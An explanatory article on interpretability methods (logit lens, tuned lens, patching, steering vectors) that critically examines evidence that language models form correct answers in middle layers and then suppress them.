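# Correct Answers in the Middle Layers of Language Models That Answer Wrongly, and What They Imply for Steering

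## How a model's middle layers are read and altered

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and converts the last layer's output into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Since 2020, researchers have applied that conversion to the numbers at a middle layer to see which tokens would have scored highest if the computation had ended there. Sometimes a model answers wrongly even though the right answer ranked near the top at a middle layer. This suggests that the model could be corrected at a particular layer rather than at its output.

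In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-chat, an open-weight chat model, about the seventeenth-century scholar Isaac Barrow. The model correctly continued "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but it continued "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with "not clear from the provided biographical information". This is a known-fact error, meaning a wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly when it is worded differently. When Jiang and colleagues decoded the layers on the failed prompt, "mathematics" had a low probability at every layer. On another fact, the correct token's probability rose in the middle layers about as much as it does in a successful answer, and then the later layers lowered it again.

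A user can't tell these failures apart, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to fix them, because the middle of the network held a correct answer to recover in the other case and may not have in Barrow's. How often does the correct answer form and then lose to a wrong one, and when it does form, is the middle of the network the right place to intervene? Both questions depend on what it means to "decode a layer", which is not straightforward.

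### The residual stream and the final scores

Llama-2-7B-chat has 32 layers, and at every token position in the prompt it keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers. The vector starts out as a fixed entry from a lookup table, one entry per vocabulary token. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position a hidden state. If h_l is the hidden state after layer l, and F_l is what layer l adds, then

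h_l = h_(l−1) + F_l

and the final hidden state, after L layers, is just a sum:

h_L = h_0 + F_1 + F_2 + … + F_L

Each F_l consists of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at a single position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that MLPs are often where the model retrieves facts. The next token depends directly on the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, so anything the model computes at the words "Isaac Barrow" can affect the answer only after attention moves it to that position.

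Because layers only add, no layer can erase what an earlier one added. It can add a vector that points the opposite way, or add enough in favour of a rival token to outweigh the earlier contribution. Either would count as suppression, meaning that later layers lower the rank of a correct token that ranked high at an earlier layer.

After the last layer the model normalizes the vector (roughly, it rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. In Llama-2-7B-chat this matrix holds 4,096 numbers for each of 32,000 tokens. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its own 4,096 numbers with the normalized hidden state, so it is high when the hidden state points in that token's direction. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

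p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax preserves order, so a token has the same rank by logit as by probability. Jiang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the top-ranked token, so it does not output a correct answer ranked second, however small the gap.

The model then appends the chosen token to the text and runs again to choose the next one. Many answers are longer than one token, which slightly complicates measurement. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The usual workaround is to track only the answer's first token.

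### The logit lens

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post about the model GPT-2, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist pointed out that one can apply the final step to any hidden state, because they all have the same length. The name for this trick is the logit lens:

logits at layer l = W_U · norm(h_l)

In this formula, norm is the model's own final normalization. At the last layer, the formula is the same computation the model uses to produce its output, so the lens reproduces the real output distribution exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, reports checking this match on every prompt. The check takes little work and would catch mistakes such as normalizing twice.

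Nostalgebraist ran the lens on the version of GPT-2 with 1.56 billion parameters and 48 layers. Very early layers often gave nonsense, or words of about the right grammatical type. Later layers gave better guesses, and the last ones mostly refined them. One test passage described a model "with 175 billion" parameters. After "175", early layers favoured "million" and the final output was a comma, and the correct word, "billion", never ranked first. In most positions, the token the model eventually chose was already among the leading candidates by the middle layers, even where it wasn't yet first.

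Those ranks are for the token the model finally chose. Studying wrong answers requires tracking the correct token instead. Its probability can mislead because a middle layer may spread probability over thousands of tokens, so the correct one can have a tiny share and still rank near the top. Jiang and colleagues therefore used rank-based measures, including top-five presence, which means that the answer's first token ranks fifth or better at a given layer.

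Nothing in the design of a transformer (the type of network behind these models) guarantees that the lens will work. Nostalgebraist imagined a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotates its vectors at every layer. It would give the same answers as GPT-2, but the lens would return garbage. The proposed explanation for why real models don't do this is that layers add to the stream rather than replace it, so a given direction tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next, and that training usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. This seems plausible, but it describes only tendencies, and models can depart from them.

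(Correction: the last sentence above should read "This is plausible, but it is an argument about tendencies, and models can depart from it.")

In one GPT-2 example, the prompt repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and the model correctly predicted "plasma" on the second occurrence. Under the lens, the word ranked low until the very last layers. Since the model did produce the word, it must have carried the information up through the layers in a form the lens could not decode. Nostalgebraist therefore called the lens a partial view.

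### Why the reading is approximate, and the tuned lens

Training fits W_U only to final hidden states. The model's actual logits are W_U · norm(h_l + F_(l+1) + … + F_L), where F_i is what layer i adds to the hidden state. The lens uses W_U on an earlier state, h_l, and drops every F, as if the remaining layers added nothing.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, showed that applying the unembedding matrix W_U directly to middle hidden states can fail badly. If the later layers add roughly the same vector for every prompt, the model can come to rely on that vector as a constant offset. A middle hidden state lacks the offset, so it is unlike the states W_U was fitted to. The way hidden states are represented also changes from layer to layer. In Pythia-12B, an open research model, two dimensions with very large variance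 appear at layer 4. Even with those two removed, the statistics of hidden states become less similar as the number of layers between them increases.

Belrose and colleagues measured the lens's bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B by averaging the probability it gives each vocabulary token over a large sample of text, then comparing this with the same average for the model's real output. Unsystematic errors in individual readings would leave the two averages in agreement, but they differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the outputs of Pythia-160M and the far larger Pythia-12B differ by 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, the lens's top token was often the input token. This bias is a problem for tracking a correct answer, since a token can rank high at some layer merely because the lens favours it there on every prompt.

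Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a learned correction for each layer:

tuned-lens logits at layer l = W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

The vector b_l stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix A_l converts layer l's coordinates to the final layer's. Training keeps the model frozen, starts with no correction, and adjusts A_l and b_l to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. Across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the resulting readings were much less biased than the plain lens's and predicted the next token better.

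The lens is trained to match the model's own output, not the truth. Belrose and colleagues count this as a strength, since training does not reward the correction for learning facts that the model lacks. It is also a drawback, because when the model answers wrongly, the training target is the wrong answer. Barez and colleagues warn that the learned correction can hide intermediate steps and make a middle layer resemble the final output. A result that holds under both lenses is therefore more trustworthy than one that depends on which lens is used.

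Barez and colleagues also describe the Jacobian lens, a newer method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It translates h_l using an estimate of how a small change in h_l alters the final hidden state, averaged over many prompts. Its readings, too, are informative only over a range of depths, which in Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

### Probes, patching and steering vectors

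A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property from a model's hidden states. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), for example, uses a logistic regression at each of the 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether physicians had labelled a case as hazardous. High accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from the hidden state, but not that later layers use it.

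Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with one from another run to test its effect on the output. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 hidden state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and placed it in a prompt about the Colosseum. The answer to the Colosseum prompt changed from "Rome" to "Paris", even though the lens had ranked "Paris" only third for that hidden state.

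Patching requires hidden states from a second run, whereas a steering vector v is fixed and can be reused across inputs. To steer the model, one multiplies v by a number α, which sets the strength, and adds the result to the hidden state at a chosen layer.

h_l becomes h_l + αv

The common recipe for v is a difference of means. One collects hidden states at layer l from examples of the behaviour one wants and from examples of the behaviour one doesn't, averages each group, and subtracts:

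v = mean(h_l, wanted) − mean(h_l, unwanted)

What the groups share cancels out, leaving only their differences. Some of these may be accidents of which examples were chosen, so careful studies use matched pairs. Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, averaged over 256 pairs of truthful and untruthful prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. *Interpretability without actionability* instead contrasts 65 hazardous cases that the model detected with 79 that it missed. It tests steering strengths from 0.5 to 10 and compares the results with those from a random direction, because a strong enough push almost anywhere in the network will change the output.

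What happens to αv after it enters the stream depends on where it enters. Added after the last layer, it meets only the normalization and W_U, so its effect is close to a fixed bonus or penalty on each token's logit. Added at layer 15 of 32, it changes the input to layer 16, which then adds something different from what it would have added, and so on up the stack. The total change in the final hidden state is

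αv + Σ_(k>l) [F_k(steered) − F_k(unsteered)]

The sum can amplify the push, turn it into something else, or largely cancel it. Attention also carries the change to later token positions, so one edit can affect words the model has not yet written. Steering in the middle layers can therefore do things that no fixed adjustment of the final scores can, but its effects are harder to predict. The choice of layer also matters a good deal, and *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) argues that logit-lens readings can guide it.

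## How the presence of a correct answer is measured, and why the top five

Claiming that a correct answer formed in the middle of a network requires a rule for when an answer counts as present. Jiang and colleagues used two rules: whether the correct token ranked first at a layer, and whether it ranked in the top five. On questions the model got wrong, the two rules give quite different impressions.

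### The same fact, asked two ways

Jiang and colleagues took their facts from COUNTERFACT, a dataset in which each fact links a subject to an object through a relation, as in (Isaac Barrow, field of work, mathematics). They wrote several templates for each relation, such as "The capital city of France is" and "What is France's capital city? It is". This gave them more than 30,000 prompts, each of which stops just before the object. They changed "plays as" to "plays in the position of" because a model might reasonably follow a footballer's name and "plays as" with something other than a position on the field, which would then have counted as an error.

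They ran the prompts through Llama-2-7B-chat, filtered out replies that contained negations or resembled a list of choices, and counted an answer as correct if the object appeared in the first ten tokens of the output. They then paired a prompt that succeeded with one that failed on the same fact. The successful prompt is meant to rule out missing knowledge as the cause of the failure, but the model could still get some facts right by chance, such as which continent a country is on.

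For each pair, they decoded the last position of the prompt at every layer and tracked three tokens: the correct token on the successful prompt, the correct token on the failed prompt, and the first token the model wrote on the failed prompt.

| Token followed | Prompt | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Successful | 77.57% | 93.21% |
| Correct answer | Failed | 31.28% | 56.71% |
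| Wrong answer the model gave | Failed | 68.04% | 92.70% |

Under the tuned lens, the probability of correctly recalled answers mostly rose steeply from near zero around layer 20 of 32. Wrong answers had noticeable probability well before that. Jiang and colleagues took this to mean that a successful model extracts the fact at some depth and then keeps it, while a failing model carries a guess from early on. The early probability of wrong answers should carry less weight, because the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final outputs, which in these cases are the wrong answers. Under the plain logit lens, the wrong answers became visible only in the last two layers.

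To find the components responsible, Jiang and colleagues also measured how far each attention block and each MLP pushed the hidden state towards the tracked token. On successful prompts, both kinds of block raised the correct token about equally, most strongly around layer 20. On failed prompts, there was still some push towards it at that depth, but near the end of the network the MLPs pushed the correct token down and the wrong one up. In a second test, on just over 200 pairs, they set the output of individual blocks to zero and recorded how the probability of the token of interest changed. Zeroing blocks at the subject's position in the first half of the network affected this probability on successful prompts but had little effect on failed ones.

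They tentatively suggest that the model misreads the question early and so retrieves too little about the subject, which allows a competing answer to win in the late layers. This fits both tests. But the evidence for misreading is weaker than the evidence for the claim about late MLPs, because zeroing a block puts the network in a state that doesn't occur in normal use.

The same curves can be used to detect errors fairly well. Jiang and colleagues trained a support vector machine (a standard classifier) on the output token's probability at every layer under both lenses. It separated right from wrong answers with 88% accuracy on Llama-2-7B-chat and 82% to 88% on three other models. The classifier uses only the output token's probabilities, so it doesn't require the right answer as input, but it also can't show whether that answer ever formed.

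On a harder test, *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reported a lower accuracy of about 75%, using classifiers trained on similar features from six models answering trivia and exam questions. For Llama-2-7B-chat on trivia, its logit-lens classifier scored 77.6%, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.1%. Jiang and colleagues' 88% may be higher partly because they used templates and split their examples at random into training and test sets, so the same relations would have appeared in both.

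### What the percentages count

It is tempting to read 56.71% as the share of failed questions on which the correct token reached the top five at some layer. Jiang and colleagues computed something else. For each relation and each layer before the output, they took the share of prompts on which the token was in the top k. They kept the highest of these shares for each relation, and then averaged over relations:

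reported figure = mean over relations of [ max over layers of (share of prompts with rank ≤ k at that layer) ]

Suppose a relation has ten failed prompts. On five, the correct token is in the top five only at layer 20, and on the other five, only at layer 25. The peak share is 50%, although the token reached the top five on every prompt. The peak share can never exceed the share of prompts on which the token reached the top five at some layer, so the peak of 56.71%, averaged over relations, is a lower bound on the average of that share. On average, then, the correct token stayed out of the top five at every layer on at most about 43% of a relation's failed prompts.

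The choice of measure affects how well the results support the study's main conclusion, that most known-fact errors happen because the middle layers never extract the fact, with suppression in some samples. The top-one figure of 31.28% fits that conclusion, as do the average probability curves, which stay low on failed prompts for most relations. The top-five figure fits it less well, because at the best layer the correct token was among the top five on more than half of the failed prompts.

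When the model went on to answer correctly, its answer ranked first at the best middle layer on only 77.57% of prompts, so the lens evidently misses some answers that the model later gives. If it misses correct answers equally often on failed prompts, a fairer estimate would be 31.28 / 77.57, or about 40%, for first place and 61% for the top five. This correction is crude, because nobody knows whether the miss rates are equal, but it shows that 31.28% shouldn't be compared with 100%.

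*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports lower figures. The lens ranked the correct token first on 0% to 17% of the prompts that the model got wrong, compared with 47% to 95% of those it got right. The tasks and models differ, so these results don't contradict the 31% figure, but that figure doesn't hold for every task and model.

The peak share is more useful to someone who must choose a single layer in advance and intervene there on every question, since only the answers present at that layer can help. To measure how often the model came close, one can use the share of questions on which the token appeared at any layer, though that figure is much easier to inflate.

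### Why rank, and why five

Rank can reveal a correct answer whose probability is too low to stand out on a plot. If "mathematics" has a probability of 0.4% at a middle layer and every other token has less, its probability curve looks flat, yet greedy decoding at that layer would output it. Liu and colleagues describe rank as a more direct proxy for the token that decoding is likely to produce. Rank also doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so doubling every logit makes the distribution sharper without changing the order of the tokens.

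The drawback of using rank is that it ignores the margins between logits. If the six highest logits run from 8.0 down to 7.7, the sixth token has 74% of the top token's probability and still misses the top five. In another hidden state, the fifth token's logit might be ten below the top token's, making it about 22,000 times less likely, and it would count as present. Liu and colleagues also used an alternative called top-p presence, which tests whether the token belongs to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 90%. That set grows when the distribution is flat, so the test is most lenient at early layers, where the set can hold thousands of tokens and the lens is least reliable.

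We count the top five tokens because those ranked above the correct one often aren't rival answers. *Density Field State Space Models* (2026), a small study of a Mamba-2 model, tracked correct answers through the layers. Mamba-2 is not a transformer, but its layers can be decoded in the same way. The names of capital cities levelled off at ranks 3 to 5 and never reached first place. Only one prompt, "Two plus two equals four", had its answer at rank 1 at any layer. At layer 33, the tokens most characteristic of the capital-city prompts were "located", "situated" and "location". A top-one rule would count these cities as absent, even though the layer may encode the correct city but not yet how the sentence will begin.

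Similarly, *Backward Lens* (2024) reports that when the models it examined got a factual prompt wrong, they mostly answered with function words such as "a" and "the". Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 model failures by hand, and only about half named an incorrect entity. The rest expressed uncertainty or were irrelevant text. In Isaac Barrow's case, "not" ranked above "mathematics".

There is also direct evidence that tokens ranked below first carry information. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) ran GPT2-XL on news articles and examined the positions where its top prediction of the next word was wrong. When the second-ranked token had held second place for at least the last seven layers, it was the right word 31.99% of the time. When it took second place only in the last layer, it was right 17.14% of the time. This suggests looking at how long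 a token stays near the top as well as whether it gets there.

None of this gives a reason to choose five over another cut-off. Lioubashevski and colleagues also used the top five, because fifth was the lowest rank that still settled before the last layer in at least 5% of cases in every model they tested. They also found that tokens settle in order of rank, the first before the second and so on, even in a GPT2-XL with random weights (up to the fourth rank). An untrained network has learned nothing, so this ordering isn't in itself a sign of knowledge. A study that reports top-five presence should also give results for a few other cut-offs, especially when, as with Jiang and colleagues, a correct token surfaces in most failures at one cut-off between one and five but not at another.

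### Three histories of a wrong answer

Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and suppose for simplicity that every city is a single token. These are invented ranks for "Canberra" in a 32-layer model:

| Layer | Never surfaced | Surfaced and demoted | Surfaced and overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 16 | 2,100 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 640 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 310 | 1 | 1 |
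| 28 | 350 | 14 | 1 |
| 32 | 280 | 90 | 2 |

In the "never surfaced" column, "Canberra" rises in rank as the model's predictions shift toward place names, but it doesn't get near the top at any layer. The correct answer can't be recovered with the lens in this case, though a probe might still find something in the same hidden states. The other two columns are identical up to layer 24, and both pass the top-five test. Both are cases of suppression, but they differ in the late layers.

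Ranks alone don't fully show whether the late layers suppress the right answer or promote a wrong one. Raw logits don't either, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the output. It helps to measure logits relative to a reference group, such as the average logit of other Australian cities. Suppose that on this scale "Canberra" is at +4 and "Sydney" at +3 at layer 24. If "Canberra" ends at 0 while "Sydney" stays at +3, the late layers have removed the support for the right answer, which falls back to the average of the other cities. If "Canberra" ends at +4 and "Sydney" at +6, the late layers have promoted the wrong answer without weakening the right one. The right answer then finishes second, two logits behind, and a modest change to the final logits might be enough to put it first.

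A top-five percentage combines demoted and overtaken answers, and it also includes tokens that reached rank 4 at one layer but never ranked first. Separating these cases requires the correct token's final rank and its logit relative to similar tokens. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the late MLPs both lowered the correct token and raised the wrong one, so the failures in that study probably include both demoted and overtaken answers.

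### How often a token surfaces by chance

A token chosen at random from 32,000 has a 5 in 32,000 chance of being in the top five at one layer. Over 32 layers the chance that it gets there at least once is at most

5 × 32 / 32,000 = 0.5%

This baseline is too low to compare with the 56.71%, because the correct answer to a question about a capital competes with other cities, not random tokens. A layer that encodes only that the answer is a city will rank cities high, including the correct one. If the top five are drawn at random from twenty plausible cities, they include the correct one 25% of the time at a single layer. If the order were reshuffled five times across the layers, the correct city would appear in the top five at least once with probability 1 − 0.75^5, or 76%. In practice a layer inherits much of its order from the layer below, so the number of effective reshuffles is unknown.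 But a realistic baseline is clearly tens of percent rather than half of one percent.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a study of why models miscount, checks at each of 36 layers of a Qwen3 model whether the true count scores higher than the other number tokens from 1 to 20. If each layer ranked the numbers independently at random, the true count would score highest in at least one layer for 84% of questions. The study avoids this problem by measuring how often the true count scores highest at a given layer, where chance is 5%.

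Some of the relations in Jiang and colleagues' data have even fewer plausible answers. One links a place to its continent. If a layer encoded only that the answer was a continent, and ranked all seven first in random order, the right one would be in the top five 71% of the time. Another relation links a company to the city of its headquarters, which could be any of thousands. The 56.71% figure weights each relation equally, so it averages over very different baselines.

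On a four-option question, top-five presence can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones once the four option letters hold the top four ranks. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tracked the ranks of the letters A to D in Pythia-6.9B on MMLU, a four-option exam benchmark. The letters reached the top ranks within the first half of the network, and the remaining layers determined which one came first. A patching experiment supported this without a lens. When they moved a hidden state from a sentiment question into an MMLU question, the model still answered with a letter if the move was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if it was at a later one.

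Checking which of the four letters ranks highest is a better measure, but chance alone would put the correct one first 25% of the time at each layer. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found that four models each settle on an option fairly abruptly. Qwen3-4B, for example, does so at layer 25 of 36. Before that layer, accuracy was close to chance and varied with the number of options. On one benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 32% with three options, 31% with four and 22% with five. The order of the options also kept changing, so a correct letter that ranks first at layer 12 but not at layer 14 may have been there by luck.

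Comparing only the option letters can also make a layer appear to have an answer when it has none. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration of* (2026) examines models that classify news as real or fake. It compares two readings of each layer, one over the whole vocabulary and one over just the two label letters. In the middle layers, the top token in the whole vocabulary is often an ordinary word. One of the two letters must still score higher than the other, but it may rank only 3,000th in the vocabulary.

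Real baselines can also be higher than the calculated ones because the lens favours common tokens. Gupta and colleagues report that at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top-ranked predictions, compared with about a third of the model's final ones, so an answer such as "The Hague" would get credit at the earliest layers for the word "The". They used the tuned lens, and retrained it with far less weight on the most common token to check that the lens wasn't causing the effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that frequency bias alone can put the correct token first on 1% to 3% of prompts, so it treats a layer as having the answer only when the correct token ranks first on at least 10%.

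### Choosing the layer afterwards

The largest figure in this literature comes from work on early exit, a technique that saves computation by stopping at a middle layer. *RAEE* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied RoBERTa-Large, an older 24-layer model that fills in missing words. It reported that when the full model was wrong, a middle layer had the right prediction in 90.66% of cases on average, so exiting there would have corrected the error.

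"Proper" is where the difficulty lies, because here one finds the proper layer by looking up the right answer. Most of their tasks also have only two labels, such as positive and negative for film reviews. If the final answer is wrong and there are two labels, any layer that disagrees with the final answer is right. On such tasks, the 90.66% means only that the prediction changed at least once on the way up. A sequence of n independent coin tosses includes at least one correct call with probability

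1 − (1/2)^n

which is 87.5% for three tosses and 93.75% for four. Twenty-four layers need to contain only the equivalent of three or four coin tosses to produce the reported figure, without any of them knowing anything.

*RAEE* also tests how much can be gained without seeing the correct answer. For each new input, the method finds the twelve most similar labelled training examples, checks which layers classified them correctly, and uses those results to choose the layer at which to exit. On the film reviews, accuracy rose from 83.60% to 84.63%. Recovering 90.66% of the errors would have raised it to about 98.5%. The average score across eight tasks rose more, from 54.05 to 63.41, with the largest gain (51.45% to 84.05%) in telling subjective sentences from objective ones. On one set of product reviews, accuracy fell by more than eleven points.

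Even the large gains could arise without knowledge in the middle layers. A layer that labels every sentence "subjective" is right about all subjective sentences. If an input's nearest neighbours are mostly subjective, the method would tend to exit at that layer and be right, but the useful information would have come from the neighbours' labels. Huang and colleagues don't distinguish this from real correction by a middle layer.

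The correct token is much less likely to rank first by chance when the candidates are a whole vocabulary. *Darkness Visible* (2026) used the tuned lens to decode a 12-layer model at 204,800 positions in ordinary text. The model's final prediction was the actual next token at 39.0% of positions, and the correct token ranked first at some layer, including the last, at about 47%. So at roughly 8% of positions, or about 13% of all the errors, the correct token ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the last. The number of candidates plausibly explains most of the gap between 13% and 90.66%, but not all of it, because the model and the task also differ.

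The freedom to pick a layer can matter even for one question. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a way of correcting answers from earlier layers and shows a TruthfulQA item that fifteen models all got wrong. Among the models it corrected, the layer that supplied the truthful answer ranged from layer 3, in both LLaMA-13B and Llama-3.3-70B, to layer 31 in Qwen3-30B. Layer 3 of a 70-billion-parameter model is in the region where Gupta and colleagues found mostly guesses based on word frequency. In several other models, the truthful answer led over a broad stretch of middle layers, often with more than 80% probability, before it collapsed near the end. Luck is a much less likely explanation for such a sustained lead than for a lead at one layer.

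### First tokens and longer answers

Tracking only the first token of a longer answer leads to both false positives and false negatives. "New York" and "New Delhi" may begin with the same token, so a model about to produce the wrong one would be counted as favouring the right one. A layer may also favour the right answer in a form that the researcher isn't tracking. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal list this as a limitation of their study, because they tracked only "B" and a model could represent option B as "b" or "second".

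The length of an answer also affects the layer at which it appears. Gupta and colleagues took factual prompts that models answered correctly and recorded the emergence layer, the first layer at which the answer's token passed a given rank. In Pythia-6.9B, one-token answers emerged at around layer 15, while the first token of a longer answer emerged at around layer 25. For three-token answers, the averages were about layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. Later tokens emerged earlier because the preceding ones make them easier to predict, as "New York" does for "City". In a dataset full of long names, knowledge will therefore seem to emerge later. If the failed questions have longer answers than the successful ones, part of the difference between them will be due to answer length. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the same answer on two prompts.

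Their design is more likely to miss an answer that comes later in the reply. They accepted an answer anywhere in the first ten tokens but decoded only the position that produces the first token. A model that is about to write "the field of mathematics" need not rank "mathematics" high until it has written "the field of". Their prompts stop just before the object to make such lead-in words less likely. Even so, when a failed reply begins "not clear from", the low rank of "mathematics" could mean either that the model failed to retrieve the fact or that it was already producing a kind of sentence that would not include it.

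One remedy is to score each candidate answer by adding up the log-probabilities of all its tokens. This separates "New York" from "New Delhi", which share a first token. But it requires a list of candidates, which turns an open question into a multiple-choice one and brings back the high baselines.

### The rank of answers that are equally plausible and wrong

The best protection against most of these problems is to also track wrong answers that the model did not give. For the question about Australia's capital, if the model answered "Sydney", one would track "Canberra" alongside "Melbourne", "Perth" and "Brisbane". The only wrong answer Jiang and colleagues tracked was the one the model gave. It cannot serve as a baseline because they selected that token because the model output it, and its 92.70% presence in the top five partly reflects this selection.

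The control tokens should be of the same type as the correct answer and about as common in text, and they should have the same number of tokens. They must also go through the same procedure. If the researcher reports the best layer for the correct answer, each control gets its own best layer too. The quantity of interest is then a difference:

excess presence = share of prompts with the correct token in the top five − share with a matched wrong token in the top five

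Suppose the correct token is in the top five on 57% of failed prompts. If matched wrong tokens are there on 50%, the middle layers mostly encode the type of word needed. If the matched tokens are there on 10%, the middle layers have identified the right answer and the later layers failed to preserve it. Jiang and colleagues' table is compatible with either explanation, though the correct token appears in the top five much more often on successful prompts, which shows that the measure responds to something beyond the type of word.

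A different control changes the question and keeps the answers fixed. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) compares layers using polarity-controlled minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ as little as possible, and takes a difference of differences. Suppose that at some layer "yes" beats "no" by 3 logits on a prompt where "yes" is right, and by 1 logit on a near-identical prompt where "no" is right. Judged on each prompt separately, the layer gets the first right and the second wrong. But its preference for "yes" is 2 logits stronger where "yes" is right, so the layer does distinguish the two prompts, and a constant bias of about 2 logits towards "yes" hides this. Subtracting one gap from the other cancels any bias that is the same on both prompts, including bias in the lens. However, the result measures only the preference between two chosen answers, so a layer can pass this test with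 both of them far outside the top five.

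## The case that the correct answer is formed and then suppressed

If a model's middle layers compute the correct answer and its last few layers then suppress it, the model could answer correctly without new knowledge if that suppression were prevented. To show that this caused a given error, a researcher needs evidence that the correct token scores higher than every other token at some middle layer, and that undoing the later layers' changes restores the correct answer. A correct token that was never ahead and only falls further behind is weaker evidence, because other tokens always fall behind as a model converges on one.

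### False examples and overthinking

This line of work starts with *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), in which Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave language models few-shot prompts, which show some labelled examples and then a new input to classify. Each prompt had one version with correct labels and another in which each class consistently carried another class's label. In a toy task, for example, tomatoes, garlic and kale were all labelled "sport". The researchers tested eleven models on fourteen text-classification datasets, with up to forty examples per prompt.

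GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, was 28 percentage points less accurate with forty falsely labeled examples than with forty correctly labeled ones. On tasks with more than two labels, its errors followed the examples and did not just reflect confusion. As the number of examples grew to forty, the model became twice as likely to choose the particular false label they implied.

Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens and computed accuracy at every layer. True and false examples gave similar accuracy in the early layers. The results split at what they call the critical layer, after which accuracy tended to rise with true examples and fall with false ones. They place the split at the first layer where the gap reaches half its final size. In GPT-J this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, and in Llama-2-7B between layers 13 and 17. On all fourteen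 datasets, decoding Llama-2-7B at layer 19 gave better accuracy than running all 32 layers, an effect they call overthinking.

Stopping early isn't an independent check on the lens. Because layers only add to the residual stream, setting the output of every layer after the sixteenth to zero leaves exactly the hidden state that the lens decodes at layer 16. It is more informative to remove only part of what the later layers add. Halawi and colleagues did this by zeroing either the late attention heads (the units that make up an attention block) or the late MLPs. These are the average accuracies, in percent, on prompts with false labels:

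| Model | Full model | Late attention removed | Late MLPs removed | All late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

In GPT-J, removing late attention accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and it lowered accuracy by only about one point when the labels were true. In GPT-NeoX-20B, none of the removals changed accuracy by more than the standard error of about 1.5 points, although stopping somewhat earlier, at layer 27, beat the full model on most datasets.

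Even GPT-J's result leaves most of its errors unexplained, because the model also got most of those prompts wrong at layer 16. The full model was wrong on 62.6% of the prompts, and decoding at layer 16 recovered a net 10.3 points, or about a sixth of the errors. The number of answers that went from right to wrong could be larger than this net figure, because the late layers may also have corrected some wrong answers.

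### False induction heads

The late attention result suggested a more specific culprit. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier passage resembling the current one and copies what came next. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do this with false labels. When the new input is "beet", such a head attends to the word "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and raises the score of "sport". To find candidates, they gave each head a score:

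score = attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

The scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers. In GPT-J, they zeroed the outputs of the five heads that scored highest on the toy task, about 1% of the model's heads. Across the fourteen real datasets, this reduced the gap between accuracy with true examples and accuracy with false ones by 38.9% on average. Accuracy with true examples fell by about 1.3 points. Zeroing five random heads had little effect. When they decoded the five heads' outputs on the toy task, they found that the heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of heads, this difference averaged about zero.

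Halawi and colleagues chose a few late heads using one task, and intervening on them reduced the gap on other tasks, which would be unlikely if the selection had fitted noise. This is good evidence that those heads cause part of the error. But the heads mostly promote a competing label, so the right label may have been outscored without being suppressed.

It is less clear that the correct label was more probable than the wrong one in the middle layers. Halawi and colleagues measured calibrated accuracy, which on a two-label task counts a prediction as correct if the right label's probability is above its own median over the dataset. This removes a constant bias towards one label, but a prediction can count as correct even when the right label ranks below the other label and far below the top of the vocabulary. Without calibration, GPT-J's early predictions were noisier and sometimes no better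 than chance, though stopping early still often beat the full model. The results show that the middle layers separate the classes better than the final layer, but they don't show that the model would have written the right label if it had stopped there.

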